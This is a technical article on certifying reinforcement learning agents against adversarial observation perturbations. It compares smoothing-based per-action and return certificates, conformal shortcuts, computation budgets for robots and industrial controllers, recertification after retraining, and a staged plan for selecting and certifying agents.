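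ProxC guarantees that at most 5% of inputs will be false approvals, meaning inputs it approves although an attack has changed their label. The 5% is a share of all inputs, so if ProxC approves 56% of them, up to 9% of its approvals could be false. The 5% is also an average over possible calibration sets, so an unlucky set can give a higher rate.

*Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate* (Zargarbashi and Bojchevski, 2025) offers a similar average guarantee for sets of possible labels. Its method uses about 150 noisy copies of each CIFAR-10 image, while earlier methods needed about 10,000.

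### When the attacker chooses the input

An ordinary smoothing certificate has a pointwise guarantee, meaning that the chance of a false certificate is at most α for any input, however it was chosen. RRISE and ProxC bound this chance only on average, over inputs like those used for calibration.

Suppose a method gives false approvals on 20 out of 1,000 images. The average rate is 2%, within a 5% limit. But an attacker who can choose which images to submit, and finds one of the 20, can submit it repeatedly. Nearly every approval the attacker receives could then be false, even though the average guarantee would still be correct for ordinary users.

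ProxC covers an attacker who receives a randomly drawn image and changes it by up to r, but not one who chooses the original image. Zargarbashi and colleagues state this limit and suggest using the method where some errors are tolerable, such as when checking large datasets or deciding which inputs need the full certificate.

RRISE's guarantee is weaker still when an attacker alters the input before the system computes the certificate. The guarantee assumes that inputs come from the same distribution as the calibration images, and an altered image doesn't. The second network is an ordinary neural network, so an attacker could look for a small change that makes it predict a vote share far above the true one. An alarm on a robot has to work on inputs altered in this way.

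The problem is worse for agents, because even an attacker limited to tiny changes can gradually steer the agent towards states where the quick check is unreliable. Trakas and colleagues point out a related difficulty with conformal calibration in control, where the controller's decisions change the distribution of its data.

One possible repair is to make the robot stop at the first step that ProxC rejects. Until an attack changes an approved action, the robot's states follow the same distribution as without an attack. But to keep the chance of such a change below 5% over 500 steps, α has to be 0.0001. Even for r = 0.28σ, the formula then requires over 31,000 calibration inputs, which should come from separate episodes so that they are independent. A return certificate needs only about 10,000 episodes.

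### Using the savings on agents

For per-action certificates, early stopping is the safest way to save computation. The agent votes for an action on each of several noisy copies of its observation. If a sensor can be wrong by up to σ/2, where σ is the standard deviation of the added noise, the preferred action needs more than 69.1% of the votes. With a permitted error of 0.0001 per step, 25 votes out of 25 are enough, after using a few separate copies to choose the action. S-DQN uses 100 copies, and CROP used 10,000.

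Close votes take longer, so the average time falls more than the longest time. A robot with a fixed deadline would have to limit the number of copies and treat a step as uncertified if the vote is still undecided at that limit.

If preparing RRISE took as much computation as it did for CIFAR-10, it would take about 100 episodes of 500 steps to save that much computation compared with using 10,000 copies per step. Compared with S-DQN's 100 copies, it would take 10,000 episodes. ProxC would only halve S-DQN's forward passes, because it would still need 50 to choose the action. RRISE and ProxC would also provide only an average guarantee.

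It is harder to save computation by predicting a return certificate with a second network, because the certificate is a single result about one agent and the predictor would not be used often enough to make up for the computation spent training it. An analytic method like LBS would have to track the effect of noise through the simulator and hundreds of choices, where a tiny change can switch the action from left to right.

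Early stopping suits return certificates much better. The certification episodes are independent and contain no attacker, since the smoothing formula accounts for the attack afterwards. A sequential test can therefore use them without extra assumptions, and it remains valid if the tester runs episodes in parallel and checks after each batch. At Freeway's speed of 1.35 seconds per episode, certifying the agent with a 10% failure rate would take about 7 minutes on average instead of 3.8 hours. Bounding the average return would save less time, because each score threshold would need its own confidence sequence.

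No published work appears to demonstrate any of these faster smoothing methods on a reinforcement learning agent. The closest experiment is by Trakas and colleagues, who tested sequential certification on simulated robots in a corridor and a maze. Their method adjusts how much room a safety filter leaves for errors in its model of the robot. It can work with a controller trained by reinforcement learning, but it doesn't use smoothing or certify against false observations. Its certificate shows only that the error rate was low enough at some point in the past, so the method adds an allowance for later increases.

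## Which certificate fits which deployment

The owner of a new agent can usually wait hours for a certificate before release. Once the agent is running, a certificate for its next action has to be ready before the action is due.

Mangal and colleagues make the same distinction for classifiers. They note that a leading method for analysing trained networks can take five minutes per image and still produces an answer for at most 80% of images. That is fast enough for an overnight check but too slow for a moving robot.

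Return certificates should be computed before release because they require thousands of complete episodes. Per-action certificates can also be used before release, as Wu and colleagues do to calculate the certified ratio, which is the share of steps whose radius is at least a given size. During operation, per-action certificates can trigger an alarm.

### How long each decision can wait

Wu and colleagues needed 2 to 9 seconds to process the 10,000 noisy copies used for one decision. Whether an agent can wait that long depends on what it controls.

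The small controller in *Hierarchical End-to-End Taylor Bounds for Complete Neural Network Verification* takes ten steps in one second of motion, also a plausible rate for a robot. For a car, suppose the agent decides only once a second whether to change lane or speed, and a conventional controller does the steering. *DEPLOY-RL* (Jang, Baek and colleagues, 2026) studies two much slower processes. A paper machine needs one decision per minute, and the Tennessee Eastman process, a standard simulated chemical plant, needs one every three minutes.

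If sampling could use the whole time between decisions, these numbers of copies would fit:

| Agent | Time per decision | Copies at the faster speed | Copies at the slower speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot (assumed rate) | 0.1 s | 500 | 111 |
| Car choosing lanes (assumed rate) | 1 s | 5,000 | 1,111 |
| Paper machine | 60 s | 300,000 | 67,000 |
| Chemical plant | 180 s | 900,000 | 200,000 |

The robot's design should assume the slower speed, because a missed deadline can cause an accident even if the average computation time is short. S-DQN's 100 copies would then take 0.09 seconds of the available 0.1, and the robot would act on an observation that is almost one step old.

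The paper machine's agent has plenty of time to compute each action, but its actions are probably continuous settings. Like the smoothed PPO agent of Sun and colleagues, it could use the median of the settings suggested for noisy copies of the reading. By the percentile formula, an attacker who shifts the reading by up to σ/2 cannot move this median outside the range between the 31st and 69th percentiles of the settings suggested for noisy copies of the true reading. If that range is narrow, the attacker can hardly affect the machine.

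An alarm is also useful only if the system has a safe alternative. Jang and colleagues switch to a conventional controller within one control cycle, and a warehouse robot can often stop. A car on a motorway can't safely stop in its lane, so if a decision isn't certified, there may be no better option than the agent's first choice.

### A certificate for a policy that nobody deploys

*Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks*, from May 2026, computed certificates for one version of its agents and recommended deploying another. Four robots share an 8 × 8 grid, and each sees a 5 × 5 window around itself as 75 numbers, all 0 or 1. The study compared several ways of training the robots' shared network:

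| Training | Success without an attack | Lowest success in 21 attack settings | Average certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.8% | 2.5% | 0.088 |
| Against attacks | 96.7% | 59.2% | 0.139 |
| Against attacks, then for a larger radius while acting | 95.0% | 77.5% | 0.141 |
| Against attacks, then for a larger radius on recorded data | 57.5% | 0.8% | 0.207 |

The success rates are for the network without smoothing, but the certified radii apply only to a smoothed version, which votes over noisy copies of the input with σ = 0.10. Voting reduced success without an attack to about 65% for all the agents, so the study deploys the network without smoothing. The certificate therefore guarantees nothing about what the robots do.

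The agent with the largest average radius almost never reached its goal under the worst attack, so choosing it would have been a serious mistake. Its radius averaged 0.207, close to the maximum of 0.22 that the study's 500 votes allow.

Computation was not the obstacle. Certifying 1,500 observations, with 532 copies of each, took about 800,000 forward passes. The attack tests ran 30 episodes in each of the 21 settings and took the equivalent of up to about 1 million forward passes.

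Even the smoothed robots would have had no guarantee against the attacks in the test. Those attacks could change each of the 75 numbers by up to 0.20, which gives a total change with a Euclidean length of up to 1.73, about 12 times the best agent's average certified radius.

The case for the deployed robots' robustness therefore rests on attack tests, which may overestimate it. Against the ordinary agent, a one-step gradient attack with a budget of 0.20 reduced success to 2.5%, while PGD with the same budget and five random starts left it at 72.5%. PGD is normally the stronger attack, so it may have been badly tuned here, or the wrong moves it caused may have done less harm.

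### After retraining

An owner who retrains an agent needs a new return certificate, even if the new agent scores higher in tests. The owner also has to recompute any bounds derived from the network's weights. *Certified Continual Learning for Neural Network Regression* (2024) gives an example with ACAS Xu, a set of neural networks for aircraft collision avoidance. Retraining broke a property that had been proved for one network. Limiting the values of some neurons restored the property, but this can make the network less accurate.

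Per-action certificates computed during operation don't become outdated when the network changes, because each one uses the current network. CROP only has to estimate the range of the new network's values again.

A model that has changed slightly may not need to be certified again from scratch. *Incremental Randomized Smoothing Certification* (2023) presents a way to reuse a classifier's certification results for a modified version, such as one whose weights are stored at lower precision to save memory.

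A similar shortcut should work for agents. Suppose the old agent is certified to succeed in at least 95% of noisy episodes. The owner feeds the new network the recorded observations from 1,000 noisy episodes, and it chooses the same action as the old one at every step. With 99% confidence, the two agents behave differently in at most 0.46% of episodes, so the new one succeeds in at least 94.5%. This takes no simulation and a tenth of the forward passes of a new certificate with 10,000 episodes. The recorded episodes must not have influenced the change to the network, and the comparison's chance of error adds to that of the old certificate. Ordinary retraining would probably change at least one action in most episodes, so the shortcut suits compression better than retraining.

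### When the simulator is wrong

An attack can magnify an error in the simulator. Suppose an agent succeeds in 95% of noisy episodes in simulation but only 90% in reality. For an attack with a total budget of σ, the certificate from the simulator gives a guaranteed success rate of 74%, but the correct guarantee is 61%, so the gap grows from 5 percentage points to 13.

The owner can avoid this problem by certifying the agent on the real paper machine, where even 100 episodes can give a useful radius. But each episode lasts eight hours, so 100 would take over a month and 10,000 would take nine years.

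Jang and colleagues therefore rely on a simulator. Their method decides whether to release a controller under a "contract", which lists the sensor noise, delays and drift the controller should tolerate and the highest acceptable failure rate, here 5%. It runs the controller about 152 times, concentrating on conditions where failure begins. A second network uses the results to predict whether the failure rate is too high. Calibration on 500 other controllers is meant to keep the chance of releasing an unsafe one below 10%. The guarantee covers ordinary disturbances but not an attacker who searches for the worst one.

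In their experiments, 4.4% of releases were unsafe. The rate rose to 7.2% when conditions differed from the contract by 10%, and to 19.4% when they differed by 30%. Regular recalibration reduced the 19.4% rate to 9.2%, but calibration can take a lot of computation. Running 500 controllers through 500 simulated scenarios each, the number that Jang and colleagues consider sufficient, takes 250,000 episodes.

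For a single controller, the simple acceptance test from *CORE-RL* looks like the better choice. It can take as few as 45 episodes, it needs no other controllers, and its guarantee applies to the controller the owner wants to use.

To handle an uncertain model, Trakas and colleagues start their robot with a safety margin known to be large enough, then switch to smaller margins as data from its operation support them. An operator could introduce an agent at a new site in the same way.

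### Who pays for repeated certificates

At the speeds that Kumar and colleagues measured, certifying a Freeway agent after each retraining adds 3.8 hours to 14.2 hours of training. If a vendor retrains an agent every week and sends the same version to 50 customers who all use it in the same environment, one certificate per update is enough, which takes about 200 hours of computation a year at that rate. If every customer has a different warehouse, each needs its own certificate, and the total is nearly 10,000 hours.

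It would make sense for the vendor to pay for recertification when it changes the network, and for a customer to pay when it changes its warehouse. Each would then have a reason to combine several small changes into one. With per-action certificates, the operator pays for extra computation at every step the agent takes.

Certifying more often also creates more chances for an unlucky sample to produce a false certificate. At 95% confidence, two or three of a year's 52 certificates could be false. Keeping the chance of any false certificate in the year to about 5% requires 99.9% confidence for each one. Certifying the same radius then takes 2.3 times as many failure-free episodes.

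### A staged plan

Certifying only the most promising agent avoids most of the computation. For example, a company might have trained 20 candidates for a delivery robot, all with noise of standard deviation σ. It wants one that completes at least half of its deliveries against any attacker with a total budget of 1.5σ. The agent must then complete more than 93.3% of its deliveries without an attacker, according to the smoothing formula.

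1. **Standard test.** The company runs each candidate for 200 noisy episodes and rejects those that complete fewer than 187 deliveries. Five remain.
2. **Attack tests.** It runs three attacks on each of the five, with 200 episodes per attack, and rejects agents that complete clearly less than half of their deliveries. Two remain, and it picks the one that did better in the standard test.
3. **Certificate.** It runs this agent for 10,000 new noisy episodes. The agent completes 9,500 deliveries, which gives a certified radius of 1.60σ at 99% confidence.

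| Stage | Candidates | Episodes per candidate | Total episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard test | 20 | 200 | 4,000 |
| Attack tests | 5 | 600 | 3,000 |
| Certificate | 1 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| All stages | | | 17,000 |
| Certifying every candidate | 20 | 10,000 | 200,000 |

The plan uses about a twelfth as many episodes as certifying every candidate. At Freeway's speed, with attacked episodes taking twice as long, it takes 7.5 hours instead of 75. But training 20 Freeway agents would take 284 hours, so the plan cuts the total time, including training, by only about 19%.

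An agent that completes 95% of its deliveries in the long run still has about a one in eight chance of failing the standard test through bad luck. The attack tests are unlikely to reject a good agent this way, because if an attack within the budget pushes success below half, the agent can't have the guarantee the company wants.

The 200 noisy episodes also certify a small radius. For an agent that completes 190 deliveries, the radius is about 1.29σ at 99% confidence, before correcting for testing 20 candidates. If the company only needed protection against a budget of σ, it might not need the third stage. It does need that stage for a budget of 1.5σ, although a test that stops early would take about 1,900 episodes on average for this agent.

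If the chosen agent fails to get its certificate, the company can try the other survivor with another 10,000 episodes. It should plan for this by allowing a 0.5% chance of error in each attempt instead of 1%.

### Choosing a certificate, or none

Per-action certificates are best when the agent picks from a short list of actions, its sensors have a known maximum error, and it can do something safe when the check fails. They also suit long episodes, where an attacker who interferes at every step quickly exceeds what a return certificate can cover. The agent needs time to process about 100 noisy copies of its observation per decision, and it has to perform well when it takes the action chosen most often across those copies.

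A return certificate is better for comparing agents before release, especially when wrong actions often do no harm. It works best with short episodes, an accurate simulator and an agent that tolerates noise. It is also the natural choice for continuous actions and for environments with random transitions.

Deterministic bounds suit small networks with few inputs, particularly when the agent can't tolerate noise or has only milliseconds to act. Wu and colleagues used CARRL, which relies on such bounds, for CartPole and motorway driving but not for Atari games, which have too many inputs for the bounds to work well. Larger networks usually need training that keeps the bounds tight. The path-finding study rejected interval bounds as too loose for its network, which had only two convolutional layers.

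Sometimes no certificate is worth the computation, as in the full game of Pong. A pilot of 200 noisy episodes can reveal this early. Putting the observed shares straight into the smoothing formula, with no allowance for sampling error, gives roughly the best bound that any number of episodes could give. If that bound is too low, the owner should change the agent or its training instead of running 10,000 episodes.

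Certificates against false observations are also a poor use of computation when the main danger is a slippery floor or a delayed motor, or when the owner retrains the agent so often that each certificate is soon out of date. Acceptance tests and attack tests are better in these cases.
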